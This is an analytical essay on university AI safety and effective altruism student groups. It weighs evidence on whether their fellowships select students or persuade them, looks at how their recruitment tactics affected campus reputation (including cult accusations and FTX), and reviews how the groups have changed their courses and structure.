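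According to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, 22 people answered the first time, averaging 3.41, and 16 answered at the end, averaging 3.69. The median was 3.5 both times, so exactly half agreed each time (11 of 22, then eight of 16). Even taken at face value, the rise in the average is equivalent to only four or five of the 16 people moving up one step.

Drop-out alone could produce a rise of that size. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can match a student's first answer with their last. If the 16 who answered at the end had all answered at the start too, their starting average would depend on what the other six said.

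| Starting average of the six who left | Implied starting average of the 16 who stayed | Change among those who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.94 | −0.25 |
| 2.5 | 3.75 | −0.06 |
| 2.67 | 3.69 | 0 |
| 3.41 | 3.41 | +0.28 |
| 4.0 | 3.19 | +0.50 |

If the six who left averaged 2.5, those who stayed became very slightly less likely to want such a career. Students with little interest in AI safety work probably do leave more often, so the true change may well be below 0.28. It could also be higher if those who left were keen students who dropped out because of exams.

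The result surprised Josh, who had hoped that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many students because most give their careers so little thought. As a facilitator, Josh didn't get the impression that participants were changing their plans either. Few took up optional work. Nobody completed a project over the reading break, and two people came to a small hackathon the week before finals.

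Josh offers several explanations. Paid jobs in AI safety are scarce and competitive, the university has few interested professors, and Vancouver has no major AI safety organization. The group had no famous alumni to point to, and some students have to think about money or their families' expectations. Josh also suspects that members didn't believe in the problem strongly enough to study for months without pay, and that people often need months or years to absorb the arguments.

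Most of these obstacles would stop even a student who found every argument convincing, so the survey is a poor measure of what students believe. The group also defined AI safety broadly, to include bias and deepfakes, and most members cared mainly about present-day risks. Some of those who disagreed with the sentence may have wanted to work on other harms from AI.

Lucy and Josh know of about seven people now working in AI safety among the roughly 50 who took part in the group's programmes. They think the group helped cause at least some of these moves. A count like this can easily include people who were already heading into the field. Lucy once mentioned AI timelines to a man at a dance class who already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience. He came to the group's events and later won places on two competitive research programmes.

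### Two out of five at Columbia

Banerjee has much less evidence, only his cohort of five EA fellows. Two chose AI safety, two global health and one climate change. A commenter on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* replied that two in five didn't seem like very strong evidence of groupthink.

The commenter is right. Two out of five is statistically compatible with between about 5% and 85% of such fellows choosing AI safety. Banerjee also doesn't report what the five thought in the first week. If the two arrived worried about AI, the course may have changed nobody's priorities. If all five arrived worried about climate change, it changed four people's priorities.

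He also observed that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had settled on AI safety, except for some who were already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology. This is harder to dismiss, but it could happen without persuasion if people with other priorities left. If only the two people he followed up with had stayed in his own cohort, the share prioritizing AI safety would have risen from 40% to 100% without anyone changing their mind. Still, the exceptions hint at some persuasion, since the people who converged on AI safety were those who arrived without firm commitments.

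### Selection and persuasion

Selection means that a course finds and keeps people who already lean towards its conclusions. It happens when students decide whether to apply, when organizers choose among them, and when some participants stop coming. Dropouts could have caused a lot of selection in the Harvard and MIT fellowship, which lost more than half of its participants within a term. Persuasion means that a course leads students to believe or intend something they otherwise wouldn't.

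Both were visible at the Harvard talk on AI and human extinction in March 2026. Among the audience members Kestin and Soares surveyed, the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% before the talk to 96% after it. Their average estimate of the risk rose from about 51% to 57%. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, about 40% agreed. AI researchers answering a similar question about the size of the risk in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

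The difference between the audience and other people was much larger than the change over the evening. Some of the difference comes from timing and wording, since Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference. But newcomers to the subject arrived with about the same estimates as people who had read a lot about it, so the event had attracted people who were already worried, whether or not they knew the arguments. A course with AI safety in its name probably also attracts students who are already worried. Half of the respondents at British Columbia already intended to work on the problem after one session.

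Surveys of the wider movement are consistent with this picture but can't confirm it. In a 2024 survey of people involved in effective altruism, about 8% had first heard of it through a local or university group, while 31% said a group had been important in getting them involved. Groups therefore seem to work largely with people who first came across the ideas elsewhere. More respondents credited 80,000 Hours (59%) and personal contacts (45%) with getting them involved.

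Highly engaged respondents were about twice as likely as less engaged ones to credit a group (41% against 19%). Groups may have made them more committed, or committed people may have looked for a group. The survey is especially weak on fellowships because only CEA's online ones were a separate answer. An organizer in Estonia estimated that courses accounted for more than 80% of members there, but only nine of 111 people who first heard of the movement through a group mentioned a fellowship in their comments.

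People who tried a fellowship and lost interest are unlikely to fill in a survey of the movement. Leaf, a British organization that runs programmes for talented teenagers, similarly notes in *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* that it is harder to get data on people who are still exploring the ideas.

### Can organizers predict who will become engaged?

Yale's EA group scored applicants from one to five on six qualities and admitted the highest scorers, until organizers noticed that some people who had barely got in became extremely engaged. Commitment may therefore not depend mainly on qualities that students already have when they apply, or at least not on ones that a good interviewer can spot.

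McCurdy and Woodside then ranked the fellows in four cohorts from 2019 and 2020 by later engagement, from becoming the group's president down to dropping out and never returning. They compared this ranking with the interview scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores predicted the order perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't predict it at all. The four correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07.

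This evidence is weaker than it looks. With at most 17 fellows in a cohort, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Commenters also pointed out that the comparison left out everyone Yale had rejected. One gave the example of professional basketball, where height is a poor predictor of which players earn most, but a team would still be wrong to ignore it when recruiting. McCurdy and Woodside replied that in some semesters they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, but agreed that applicants had already selected themselves by filling in a form, doing some reading and turning up.

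Selection could therefore still explain Yale's result. The result suggests organizers could not see what made the difference, which might have been a hidden quality of the student or something that happened during the fellowship. McCurdy and Woodside knew of only about three rejected applicants who later got involved, and all of them had reapplied and taken the course. The course may have mattered a lot, or rejection may put people off.

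An effective altruism group at the London School of Economics compared the applicants it admitted to its course with the roughly 60% it turned away. Admitted students were 35% more likely to engage with the group in other ways, such as going to a social. The difference disappeared once the organizers accounted for application scores, so they concluded that the course probably hadn't caused it. Applicants who already understood effective altruism, or had a record of altruism, engaged more.

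The study was small, and because the scores had largely decided who got in, controlling for them leaves little to compare. It also measured engagement only during the course. The organizers expected the main benefits to be in career plans and independent reading, but had only anecdotes to support this.

The organizers found that applicants who scored higher for open-mindedness, judged by their account of a time they had changed their minds, engaged less with the group. Hawking would predict this, as the example of the imaginary sceptic Alice suggests. The organizers thought such people might prefer to read widely, but that the result was most likely a fluke of the small sample.

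### Studies with a comparison group

The closest thing to a proper experiment comes from outside AI safety. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, tested a nine-week online course on effective animal advocacy, effective altruism and career planning. It invited 161 of the 321 applicants at random and turned the rest away.

Six months later, invited applicants were more likely, by roughly 20 percentage points, to report at least a small change to their long-term career plans. Their attitudes, including their views on which causes matter most, had hardly changed. The organization suggested that many applicants already held suitable attitudes but had not yet found a career to match. If campus fellowships work the same way, they mostly help students act on what they already believe, which is how Levin explained the effect of retreats.

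The result is tentative. More people in the control group did not answer the final survey, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. When the research organization Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods, the effects were about as large but none was statistically significant. Only 42 of the 161 people invited finished the whole course, which would dilute any effect on those who finished.

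Leaf ran a less strict comparison for a 2023 residential programme that drew 755 applications. Three months afterwards, it compared accepted teenagers with those it had narrowly rejected, adjusting for differences between them. Leaf found some positive changes but called the results "disappointing" given the cost, and stopped prioritising residential programmes. It later reported that most participants in its online courses had changed their career plans, but it gave no comparison group, and teenagers often change their plans anyway.

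### Counting graduates in AI safety jobs

Course providers usually publish job figures. Organizers in Cambridge, England, ran the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment course centrally. Of the 342 people admitted, 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of the 342 (36%) did.

The application forms show how much of this increase could be due to persuasion. Of the 105 people who had moved into the field, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in it. The other 20 had different plans or none. The course team believed that most of those 20 would not otherwise have entered AI safety, and that the course had helped the 85 get there sooner or do better work. By the team's account, the course redirected at most about 6% of the people it admitted. Some of those 20 might have entered the field anyway, since AI was constantly in the news in 2023.

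BlueDot, which now runs AI safety courses, advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. If that rate held for all of its more than 10,000 alumni, at least 2,500 of them would have landed such roles, but BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. The 25% figure presumably covers only some of the alumni or includes jobs outside that field.

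Thomas-Walters (2026) criticizes BlueDot's figure for lacking a definition, a denominator and a method. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters, an evaluation researcher, audited 17 programmes, including Pathfinder and the Global Challenges Project, and found that none had published results for a comparison group. Only two had reported the response rate for the survey behind their claims. A former head of BlueDot's AI safety courses has also raised the problem of causation, writing that people take a course because the subject already interests them.

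Student groups' figures have the same weakness. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that more than 15 members found AI safety roles in what they call an outlier year. They advise other groups to look deliberately for talented fellows and invest heavily in them. That may be good advice, but a group that follows it is both selecting talented people and helping them, so the number of placements can't show how much the fellowship contributed.

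### What this means for the criticism

If selection explains most of the pattern, the charge of manipulation is much weaker. The case for spending heavily on recruitment is also weaker, because many of the recruits would have come anyway. But Hawking's argument still holds and becomes more important, because it is about which people a group attracts and which it drives away.

If persuasion explains more of it, the funnel's defenders are right that the courses matter, and it becomes urgent to know whether the courses persuade students through argument or through the prospect of making friends.

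The evidence so far suggests that fellowships select for students' beliefs more than they change them, and that they have a modest effect on plans. They could still have large effects on a few people, because an average can barely move even if two students out of 30 reorganize their lives. Nikola's model of engagement relied on such people.

### A study that could tell them apart

Fellowships with more applicants than places could assign the places by lottery, as retreats could. Yale's organizers already guaranteed a later place to applicants they couldn't fit in, and several people accepted, so a lottery would change only how a group decides who waits. Before the draw, every applicant would estimate the risk from AI, rank the problems they consider most important and state their career plans. Everyone, including those who dropped out, would answer again later, using code names so that researchers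 could match each person's earlier and later answers.

Asking a random sample of other students the same questions would measure selection into the course by showing how much applicants already differed from their peers. Comparing the first answers of students who finished with those of students who left would measure selection by drop-out. The effect of the course itself is the difference that develops between people who were admitted and people still waiting for a place.

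The second survey has to come before the waiting students start the course, which in most groups would be after about four months. To learn whether changes last, a group could ask students who lose the draw to wait a full year, though students about to graduate could not take part. Researchers could also look up everyone's jobs a few years later, but they would then be comparing people who took the course early with people who took it late.

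Students should also state the best objection to their own view before and after the course, as they should at a retreat. Committed people may find this hard. One commenter on Banerjee's post had asked several people with careers in longtermist AI work for the strongest arguments against longtermism, and none could say much. Graders should not know which students took the course, and at least one should be a sceptic about AI risk.

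If the fellows become more worried and more confident than the waiting students but no better at arguing both sides, Banerjee's fears about the courses look justified. A course could also teach students to argue both sides without changing their average level of worry. This outcome would be closest to what the official syllabus promises.

Some organizers will object to turning good applicants away by chance. In the comments on Thomas-Walters's audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research mentoring programme, argued that there may be only a few years before AGI and that choosing even slightly weaker researchers would be a serious loss. The objection is weaker for introductory courses, whose organizers have not shown that they can tell who will benefit. Thomas-Walters also proposes an easier method that needs no lottery, comparing what happened to applicants just above and below the admission cut-off.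 Most single programmes have too few applicants near the cut-off for this to work, so they would have to pool their records.

A lottery would need several groups too. If answers on the British Columbia scale typically vary by about one point, detecting a difference of 0.28 would take around 200 students on each side of the lottery. That would require about seven groups, each with as many applicants as UBC AI Safety had in its first term, or perhaps four if students' first answers predict their later ones well. The number would be somewhat higher in practice, because some students won't answer and members of the same discussion group influence one another.

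## Did these tactics damage the groups' reputation on campus?

Recruitment tactics put some students off, but there is no good evidence that they damaged the groups' reputation campus-wide. Organizers and former organizers heard students call effective altruism (EA) groups cults, yet in surveys from the same period most students had never heard of EA. Nearly all of this evidence is about EA groups. The main exceptions are a national newspaper article about AI safety clubs and one instructor's account of what students think about AI.

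### The word "cult"

A friend of Hawking's still asks herself what an effective altruist would do, but she didn't join because the movement seemed "a bit totalising", as if it would take over her life. She got this impression from one introductory talk and the movement's general reputation.

*Bad Omens in Current Community Building* describes another friend of Hawking's, who works on Bayesian statistics, has an offer from a trading firm and hopes to give some of his income to charity. On paper he is close to an ideal recruit, but he freely calls effective altruism a cult and won't donate to its causes. As far as Hawking knows, he has never been to an EA event. Hawking had heard much the same from other mathematicians at the university. Some people told Hawking that the movement wanted to trick students into signing away their future income in return for joining, which sounds like a garbled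 version of the Giving What We Can pledge.

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee writes that people at Columbia told him the EA club was a cult, which intrigued him. A friend who was taking the fellowship told him something new each week, so he had a better source than the rumour. Students without such a friend may have stayed away, but Banerjee had no way to count them.

The Global Challenges Project organizer who replied to Hawking agreed that effective altruism can seem cult-like, because groups put a lot of effort into outreach and members take an intense idea very seriously in their own lives. The second reason would remain even if a group dropped all its scripts and spreadsheets, since it would still be asking 19-year-olds to consider giving away a tenth of their income or planning a career around the risk of human extinction.

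### The Cambridge fair

The only count of students calling effective altruism (EA) a cult comes from the Cambridge organizer who preferred groups built around a single problem. At a freshers' fair, where student societies recruit new members, a separate stall for one such group happened to be just past the EA stall. People at that stall overheard about ten groups of three say they thought EA was a cult. Some 2,000 to 3,000 people passed through, so these roughly 30 people made up 1–1.5% of them.

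The true share could easily be higher. People at the stall could hear only those who spoke up nearby, and most of the crowd probably had no opinion. In a street survey at Stanford around that time, 17% of students knew of effective altruism. If the same was true in Cambridge, only 340 to 510 people at the fair knew enough to have a view, and 30 would be 6–9% of them.

The number could also fall to ten, or at most 0.5% of the crowd, if one person in each group said "cult" and the other two just laughed. "Cult" is an easy joke to make about any society with an earnest stall, and organizers are more likely to remember it than a comment like "they seemed nice".

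One commenter was reluctant to make changes based on a few 18-year-olds' quick impressions, and didn't want the movement to give up useful tools for fear of "a few sarcastic teenagers". They would rather hear from capable people who shared some of the movement's goals, had thought hard about them and still decided not to take part.

The organizer answered that these were students at a leading science university, many of whom would go on to be influential. More conscientious students might not make such remarks, but they would hear them. It also seemed to the organizer that many of the students making the remarks had come across effective altruism before that day, and later-year students go to the fair too. The organizer added that a group can change how it recruits much more easily than it can change its ideas. The commenter agreed that groups might be losing able people in this way, but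 still considered the remarks weak evidence.

They are weak evidence about whether effective altruism is mistaken, but more useful as evidence about reputation, because a reputation is largely what people believe without having looked closely.

The organizer thought the problem was getting worse, and compared gossip to an infection. If ten people start a rumour and everyone who hears it passes it on to 0.8 others on average, about 50 people will have heard it by the time it dies out. If the average is above one, the rumour keeps spreading until there are few people left who haven't heard it. The organizer guessed that Cambridge was near or past that point, because enough students now knew something about effective altruism to find it worth gossiping about.

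### Free books

The organizer asked a couple of acquaintances outside the movement what bothered them. One complaint was that groups gave away many copies of books by long-standing members, which felt like doctrine to outsiders. A commenter who had worked for EA London in 2018 had heard someone compare the books to free Bibles.

Another commenter had collected more than 50 free books at college events, including the complete works of Adam Smith and John Stuart Mill, and didn't think EA groups were unusual. Someone replied that the problem was the message that came with the books, since a free copy of Adam Smith doesn't usually come with the claim that this is how to think about morality.

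The Boston group lends books instead of giving them away. Lending costs less and implies that the reader will eventually be done with the book, which people don't expect of scripture. One commenter read a borrowed book within a couple of weeks to avoid keeping its owner waiting.

Free books attract people. When researchers at New York University offered students several links at the end of a survey, 5.7% of the whole sample clicked the one for a free book, and under 2% clicked the one for the movement's main website. The researchers didn't ask whether the offer made anyone suspicious.

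Giving away fewer books might not improve the groups' reputation much. One commenter, a data scientist in their thirties about to start an online introductory course, suspected that people who mention books or donations are using them as a convenient explanation for a vaguer unease. The commenter had not thought of the word "cult", but found the focus on recruiting young students "a bit predatory" and said that members seemed alike and had all read the same things.

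### What students knew and thought

*Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* (2022), a New York University survey of 938 students, is the best evidence on what ordinary students thought before the FTX scandal. The researchers recruited the students over two days in April 2022 and paid them $20 each. About 41% said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 7.4% of the sample could explain it when asked. Rethink Priorities found in *How many people have heard of effective altruism* that such claims are unreliable among the wider public too.

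The students then read a one-page introduction to the movement's ideas and rated their agreement from one to seven. The average was 4.8, and a quarter answered six or seven. Of the roughly 69 students who already knew what effective altruism was, about three quarters agreed with the ideas and only eight disagreed. If the groups had made themselves widely disliked, the students who knew of them would probably have been more hostile.

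But the question was about ideas, so Hawking's friend, who found the movement totalising but likes the concept, would have counted as favourable. Only 1.9% of the sample had been to an EA event at the university, so very few had experienced the tactics in person. The sample may also lean towards the movement, because two thirds of respondents came through another participant's referral link and 13% thought the person who told them about the survey was involved in effective altruism. The researchers considered whether outreach puts students off, but wrote that they had not designed the survey to test this.

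Awareness of effective altruism varied a lot between campuses. Emma Abele of the Global Challenges Project surveyed 100 students in person at each of several universities. Besides the 17% at Stanford, 16% had heard of it at Brown, 13% at the London School of Economics, 6% at Chicago and 3% at Columbia. With awareness this low, the rumour that reached Banerjee can't have spread across the whole campus.

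Low awareness of the movement limits the total damage, but the students AI safety groups most want are somewhat more likely to know of it. At New York University, this was true of students of computer and data science and those with higher test scores. A bad reputation among mathematicians could drive away many of a group's best candidates and barely show up in a survey of the whole student body.

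Students in the survey were also lukewarm about AI safety itself, which politer recruiting would not fix. After reading that some experts see uncontrolled AI as the biggest extinction risk, they rated the argument's plausibility at 3.9 out of 7 on average. Of seven possible careers, they were least interested in reducing the risk from AI and most interested in reducing extreme poverty.

Students have since become much more familiar with AI, but not necessarily more receptive to safety groups' arguments. *How my students think about AI* (dvd, 2026) describes discussions with students at an American public university, most of them non-technical. Many expected AI to wreck their job prospects, but saw talk of "rogue" AI as a way for companies to escape blame, as if Ford sold a car with faulty brakes and complained about rogue cars. This is a teacher's summary, not a poll, and about 40% of undergraduates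 surveyed at Harvard in 2024 called extinction risk from AI a global priority. Still, dvd's students could easily see an AI safety club as speaking for the industry, even if it recruited politely.

### In the newspapers

The most prominent coverage was a Washington Post article by Nitasha Tiku in July 2023, which Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a forum post, quotes the subtitle, which begins "A billionaire-backed movement is recruiting college students". Tiku counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses and reported organizer pay. A month later, Banerjee expected that pay to cause a scandal at Columbia.

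Tiku's main example was Stanford AI Alignment, which a student named Gabriel Mukobi had announced in a blog post the summer before. Mukobi drew the plan as a tree. The group would recruit many students, shown as the soil, and "funnel" the most promising up through the trunk. To avoid "reputational hazards", it would focus on students and not seek out AI professors who didn't share its outlook. Other organizers would have found this unremarkable, but in a newspaper the effort to protect the group's reputation looked worse than most of the problems it was meant to prevent.

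The article also reports that Mukobi's email advertising a seminar mentioned human extinction and free bubble tea, but not effective altruism or longtermism. His group stopped giving away *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, after an old racist email by its author, Nick Bostrom, came to light. When Tiku told Mukobi that some people found the movement cultish, Mukobi said he understood the concern.

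Tiku quotes critics who call the movement's claims unscientific, closer to religion than research, and a distraction from harms such as biased algorithms. None of the named critics is a student complaining about recruitment. Meanwhile, 100 students had completed the student group's courses, faculty interest was growing, and the computer science department was planning its own class on alignment. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who thought climate change was a bigger threat than rogue AI, had come to accept that there should be room to think about AI safety, though he credited ChatGPT for this rather than the group.

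The cult comparison was still around in 2026, when Penn's student magazine, 34th Street Magazine, covered the revival of the university's EA club. Its article *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* refers to a "pseudo-religious mystique" and reports that the movement's fiercest critics see a "secular doomsday cult". It also includes the members' reply that what looks like indoctrination comes from an urgent need for talented young people.

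The old Penn club became inactive because its organizers left, not because it had a bad reputation. By 2024, they had all either graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. Those who left for AI safety counted as successes in the recruitment funnel, but when Hazem Hassan arrived on campus hoping to join, the club's online chat was empty.

Some of the harm to the movement's reputation came from members' behaviour, which can put students off a group regardless of its pitches or engagement targets. The magazine interviewed a woman who had attended a summer programme for teenagers with funding from EA donors. Three men there challenged her views on women's equality. One of them, an instructor, took her aside from the party on the last night and left her in tears. She has since limited her contact with the movement. Earlier, in 2023, TIME published seven accounts of sexual harassment, coercion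 and assault within the movement.

### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Any later fall in interest could be due to the scandal, the lost money or both.

Few students seem to have connected effective altruism with FTX at first. Between November 2022 and February 2023, Rethink Priorities asked students what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023) reports that 13 of the 233 who had come across the movement mentioned FTX or its founder. When CEA asked some university organizers in May 2023 how worried they were about their group's image on campus, the average answer was 3.8 out of ten. Two organizers mentioned FTX, and both said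 they had seen no effect.

A commenter objected that 13 out of 233 is not so few, and that students whose opinion had fallen might not mention FTX when asked for a definition. The commenter would have asked students directly whether they had any concerns about the movement. The survey also ended months before Bankman-Fried's trial brought the story back into the news.

The scandal did more damage inside the movement. Members' satisfaction fell by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, and over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Student groups depend on a few volunteers, so a group could shrink because its organizers were discouraged, even if other students thought no worse of it.

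### The Dutch figures

The clearest numbers on a decline come from the Netherlands. Leong (2024), in *How well are university groups doing post-FTX?*, asked organizers what they had noticed, and James Herbert gave approximate totals for Dutch university groups. Students completed 291 introductory fellowships in 2022 and 212 in 2023, a fall of 27%. Herbert said that the totals exclude AI safety courses and that organizers were seeing far less interest in EA programmes but a lot in AI safety ones.

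The starting year was exceptional. According to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*, completions of all introductory programmes in the country, including those outside universities, rose from 45 in 2021 to 400 in 2022, while the number of university groups grew from one to 13. New groups may attract a backlog of interested students in their first year and fewer in their second. Even after the fall, the university groups alone had more than four times as many completions as the whole country had in 2021.

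Students who once could choose only an EA fellowship could now also take an AI safety course. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) lists finding something for people to do after the introductory AI safety course as the Dutch groups' top priority. If many of the missing 79 students were taking that course, they had switched subjects rather than turned against campus recruitment.

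Some of the decline happened outside campus groups. New Giving What We Can pledges fell by about 70% in 2023, and CEA's online courses shrank too. Online courses aren't promoted with stalls or weekend retreats, so campus tactics are an unlikely cause. Leong mentioned another problem in Sydney, where fewer students were coming to campus after the pandemic.

AI safety groups, meanwhile, used many of the same methods and more than doubled in number between late 2022 and 2024. These methods evidently don't stop a group from growing when its subject is in demand. But the release of ChatGPT made AI safety more topical in the same month that the collapse of FTX embarrassed effective altruism. Comparing numbers before and after that month can't separate the effect of tactics from the effects of those events.

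The cause of hostility can be just as hard to trace in a single case. Answering a question from Leong in May 2026, a new organizer said that about 200 people had come to talk at their EA group's stall that year, and that one had told them they helped rich people feel good while doing harm. Later, another club pulled out of a joint event after its members raised concerns about effective altruism, and the organizer did not yet know what those concerns were. The organizer suspected that FTX was behind the hostility, though the visitor had not mentioned it.

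We can clearly blame the tactics only when people describe what put them off. Hawking was put off by the offer of a walk with a committee member. Crystal Lin, a co-president of the University of Toronto's EA club, told 34th Street Magazine that her CEA mentors were "proselytize-y" and that she quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental". The collapse of FTX can't explain the earliest complaints, since Hawking wrote six months before it and the comparison with free Bibles dates from 2018. To find out how many students the groups lost through such experiences, someone would have to compare campuses where organizers changed their methods with campuses where they didn't, since the news about FTX and ChatGPT reached both.

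## What have groups done differently, and does it answer the criticism?

Many AI safety groups have separated from EA clubs, moved the readings into their meetings or added technical work. These changes mostly answer the complaints about hidden aims and unread texts. They do less for students who disagree, and selective admission and members-only events may make things harder for them. Most of the evidence comes from AI safety groups, but the debate over separation and a proposal for groups built around inquiry came from EA.

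At the 2024 workshop, AI safety organizers voted on claims about how to run a group. Not everyone voted on every claim, and the half votes presumably came from people who were undecided.

| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Participants should do the readings during sessions | 9 | 2 |
| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| A group should try to collaborate with an AI ethics club on its campus | 8 | 0.5 |
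| Research projects are a good next step after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| It is fine to share socials with the campus EA club | 3.5 | 9 |
| Even introductory fellowships should include hands-on work such as coding | 2.5 | 7 |

### Separating from effective altruism

In August 2023, MacAskill suggested in the comments on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that AI safety should have its own movement. Global health and farmed animal welfare already had movements outside EA, but AI safety had largely developed within EA, and MacAskill feared that it would end up "eating EA". If AI safety were separate, EA could return to asking how to do the most good, a question that would still matter if AI progress slowed or the case for AI safety turned out to be wrong in important ways.

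The former organizer who thought CEA would fund anyone claiming to prioritize AI safety had helped restart a campus EA club, but the president and almost all the regular members were focused on AI safety and mainly wanted to start reading groups about it. The organizer left because the others wouldn't engage with criticism of AI safety. A separate AI safety group would have given those members somewhere else to go, but it wouldn't have made them more willing to hear criticism.

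One commenter raised this problem with MacAskill's idea, asking whether a split would further reduce intellectual diversity, since people with different priorities still talked to each other in shared groups and at conferences. Another expected many AI safety people to keep attending EA conferences. A third suggested that AI safety might not need to be a movement. Most global health work isn't one, and avoiding a movement would be a direct way to avoid groupthink.

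The separation went ahead anyway, as Kairos took over support for AI safety groups. On campus, organizers worried that EA would put off students curious about AI safety, and that its reputation would affect how people saw their groups. Those who preferred to stay close to EA clubs pointed out that the two clubs often shared organizers and could motivate each other's members. Some suggested occasional joint events as a compromise.

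Organizers were much keener to work with AI ethics clubs. Working with these clubs may also protect better against groupthink, because their members are more likely to think that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But organizers were wary of running a joint introductory course with a group that had a very different focus, and the two sides would have had to respond to each other's arguments in such a course.

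A separate group can still recruit through EA networks. According to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh learned from organizers they met at a Global Challenges Project workshop that they could start UBC AI Safety, and they looked for their first teammates partly through the university's EA club.

Separation therefore addresses Banerjee's complaint that a course on doing good kept leading to AI, but it doesn't affect how facilitators handle objections or what organizers write down about people.

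### Clubs built on technical work

Someone who had run marketing for Columbia's EA group thought that AI safety groups were offering the wrong thing. One of the group's posters invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but not the talented machine learning students the group wanted. The former marketer recommended imitating ML @ Berkeley, a club of about 50 students who spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects. Some of the projects became published papers. The club paid nobody and accepted about 7% of applicants.

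A club like this suits a sceptic such as Hawking's Alice. She would learn something useful whether or not she came to believe that AI might cause human extinction, and she could belong without saying what she believed.

An organizer familiar with Oxford's programme warned that machine learning students want research projects so badly that a group offering them first may mostly train people who want to make AI more capable. Oxford therefore ran projects after the introductory course. The former marketer replied that a group could see who cared about safety during an initial training programme, and that talking about AI risk a lot at socials and inviting researchers to dinner might do most of the persuading. That raises the problem Hawking described again, where students adopt a view because of the company they keep.

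The group at the University of Southern California combined the AGI Safety Fundamentals readings with material from a more technical course built on coding and published papers. It attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester. One organizer had the impression that students preferred the technical material, especially the coding. But many members remained unconvinced of the existential risk, so the organizer planned to add more discussion of it.

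The trial attracted skilled students without requiring them to agree. Open inquiry should sometimes produce that result, though it looks like a partial failure as recruitment. The group does not appear to have published how many of the 30 finished or went on to work in AI safety. USC AI Safety's undated *About Us* page still lists a curriculum, discussions and project work.

Technical programmes have had mixed results elsewhere. Georgia Tech's group ran self-study cohorts for about 40 people, two of whom still work with the group. Khire and colleagues concluded that a demanding curriculum needs close contact, and replaced the cohorts with workshops of two or three hours. Organizers also mentored six research projects, but Khire and colleagues expect only two to be publishable, mainly because students and organizers lacked time. Some members do much better, and the group counts 13 papers at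 leading conferences in two years.

At British Columbia, 15 students met for four hours every Thursday evening for seven weeks, and few dropped out. They got only halfway through the first chapter of the curriculum. The facilitator attributed the good attendance mostly to luck and thought free food had probably helped most. After the group's optional projects failed, Lucy and Josh's successors planned to include a project in every course, such as a blog post or a replication of a paper, with project ideas prepared in advance.

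Technical work also can't settle whether training safety researchers reduces the danger, so a project club still needs somewhere to argue about it. A commenter on Kairos's 2026 funding announcement worried that better safety work may simply let AI companies move faster. A university organizer replied that safety is the more neglected field, so training one safety researcher is probably worth it even if the programme accidentally trains one capabilities researcher too. The first commenter was not satisfied, and wanted a robust programme that encourages people to leave if they think they are making things worse.

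### Changes to the course

Organizers moved the readings into the session because many students didn't read at home, and so that everyone would discuss a text they had all just read. They also recommended paper copies, which students can write on without being distracted by other browser tabs.

UBC AI Safety spent about an hour of each session on silent reading and an hour on discussion, with dinner and no homework. MIT's group also assigns no work outside its weekly meetings, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026). Georgia Tech's organizers are considering returning to in-session reading because many of their fellows stopped reading the assigned texts.

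This is a good answer to the worry that students skim a text and come away believing its conclusion. But an hour of reading a week is only seven hours over UBC's seven sessions, while the 2022 AGI Safety Fundamentals course included about 17 hours of readings and exercises over the same period. Students now read less, and only what the organizers chose. Anyone who wants to know what critics say has to look it up afterwards.

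In Buenos Aires, organizers kept the homework and instead split participants into two groups at each session. Those who had done the homework went straight to open questions, while the others got a short summary. This saves time, but the second group depends on the facilitator's version of the argument.

The August 2023 post about one-sided arguments for AI safety proposed a more direct remedy. A facilitator would open by asking someone to summarize the argument, then check whether participants could make a strong case for it and against it. The post also advised facilitators to invite disagreement and not to try to persuade people. They would still push back on weak objections rather than approve of every idea.

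This change would help Alice the most, because her objections would become part of the exercise instead of an interruption. It would take only a few minutes a week, but neither UBC AI Safety nor Georgia Tech's group mentions it in its retrospective. The closest example is UBC's launch event, where organizers read out statements such as "I am hopeful about the development of AI", and people stood along a line from agreement to disagreement and talked to their neighbours. The activity was popular and let everyone see the range of opinion, though it takes some nerve to stand alone at one end of a room of 50 people.

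Georgia Tech's organizers plan to spend less of the course on technical papers and more on strategy and "motivating AI safety". This could give students more time to examine whether the danger is real, a question critics thought courses rushed, or it could just mean more time spent persuading them. The outcome will depend largely on whether the new readings include work by people who reject the case that AI is dangerous.

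Groups have changed least in how they learn from people who leave. At Georgia Tech, technical discussion groups shrank to about half their starting size, and policy groups to about 85%. The organizers now suggest starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people so that five or six remain. This keeps the discussions going but doesn't show whether the people who left were bored, busy or unconvinced. UBC's founders recommend asking for feedback at events, but this reaches only the people who came. An anonymous form or a call from someone outside the group would probably work better.

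### Groups that investigate a question

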